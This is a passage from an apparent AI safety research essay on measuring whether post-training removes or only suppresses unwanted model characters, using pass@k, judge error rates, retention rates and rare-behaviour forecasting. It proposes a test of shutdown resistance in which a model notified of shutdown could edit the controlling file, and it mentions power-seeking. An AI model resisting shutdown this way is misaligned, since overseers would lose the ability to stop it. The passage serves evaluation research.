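Pass@1,000 would therefore be 63 percent for a character that doesn't exist, and it would approach 100 percent with more samples. Lucky guesses inflate mathematics scores in the same way.

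Judge errors can also create a false difference between two models. If the judge makes ten times fewer mistakes on the trained model's tidier replies, pass@1,000 for the same nonexistent character falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent. An experimenter might conclude that training had nearly removed the character. Subtracting the judge's average error rate helps only with very large samples. To distinguish a true rate of 1 in 10,000 from judge errors at the higher rate by two standard deviations, an experimenter would need about 440,000 replies and the exact error rate.

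The training also differs, since most of the pass@k evidence comes from RLVR on mathematics and programming, whereas developers shape characters largely through supervised and preference training. Preference training can reward the manner of a reply, and a learned reward model's graded scores can keep changing a trait after a pass-or-fail reward would have stopped. RLVR's effects on coverage may therefore be a poor guide to how the rest of post-training affects characters.

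A character also appears over the course of a conversation, while a mathematics problem usually has one prompt and one final answer. If replies were independent, a character that appeared in 0.1 percent of them would have about a 5 percent chance of appearing in a conversation with 50 replies. But each reply becomes part of the next prompt, so one resisting reply can make further resistance more likely. Wolf and colleagues also show the opposite effect, in which a user has to supply more text to bring out the bad component after well-behaved replies early in a conversation. Pass@k for single replies doesn't measure either effect, and a single resisting reply doesn't establish a consistent pattern of aims.

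### Measuring pass@k for characters

Researchers could test this directly by using OLMo-3's published checkpoints to compare the model after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RLVR. They could also train three copies of one checkpoint, rewarding the first only for correct mathematics, penalizing the second for portraying the character, and training the third to imitate replies that don't portray it. Comparing these copies would separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of targeting the character.

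Resistance to shutdown is a convenient character to test because a program can check some of the behavior. In a simulated task, researchers could notify the model of a shutdown and give it access to the file that controls the shutdown. The program would record whether the model changes the file. A language model could judge other replies, with people checking every positive verdict and a sample of the negative ones. To distinguish a character from an isolated act, researchers would continue the conversation and see whether the same aim appears in other situations.

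The prompts should include neutral questions, descriptions of a character who resists, direct requests to play one, and longer conversations. Every model would receive the same text, written so that a purely pretrained model could continue it. Yang's analysis suggests adding more prompts before drawing more samples from each. With 1,000 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, a judge with a 0.1 percent error rate would produce about 1,000 false reports per model, which people could check by hand.

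Researchers could then plot pass@k for each kind of prompt and use Yang's method to test the differences between models. They could also borrow a measure from Wu and colleagues, the retention rate

P / (P + S),

where P is the number of prompts on which both models show the character and S is the number on which only the base model does. A high retention rate with a much lower pass@1 would indicate demotion. A rate near zero, even on direct requests, would be evidence of practical removal on the tested prompts.

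To estimate rates too low to sample, researchers could adapt a method from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each prompt, they estimate the probability p_i that a reply shows an unwanted behavior. If users send n prompts and receive one reply to each, the chance that at least one reply shows it is

1 − Π(1 − p_i).

This equals pass@n when every prompt has the same p. In practice, a few prompts with high p often account for most of the risk.

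Jones and colleagues forecast those highest values from a smaller test. They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line,

log(1/n) = aψ + c,

to the ten highest scores, where n means that one prompt in n scores at least ψ. Suppose the top 1 percent of prompts have p of at least 0.0001 and the top 0.1 percent have p of at least 0.001. The line then predicts that one prompt in 100,000 has p of at least 0.02. A test with 1,000 prompts would probably not include a prompt this risky, but a widely used service would soon receive one.

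Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also applied the method to power-seeking actions. The forecasts depend on a few extreme prompts and on future prompts resembling the tested ones, so they would not cover a new way to bring out the character.

Jones and colleagues can also calculate the probability of a specific reply without waiting for it to appear. That gives a lower limit on the probability of a character, because many other replies could portray the same character. The limit may be far below the true probability, and a change in the model's style could lower it without making the character any rarer.

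The experiment should end with retraining. Researchers would teach an invented character to one copy of a model, train it out again, and then fine-tune both that copy and an untouched one on a few examples of the character. Inventing the character ensures that the untouched copy has never learned it. If the first copy picks up the character faster, it had retained something of it, even if none of its samples had shown the character.
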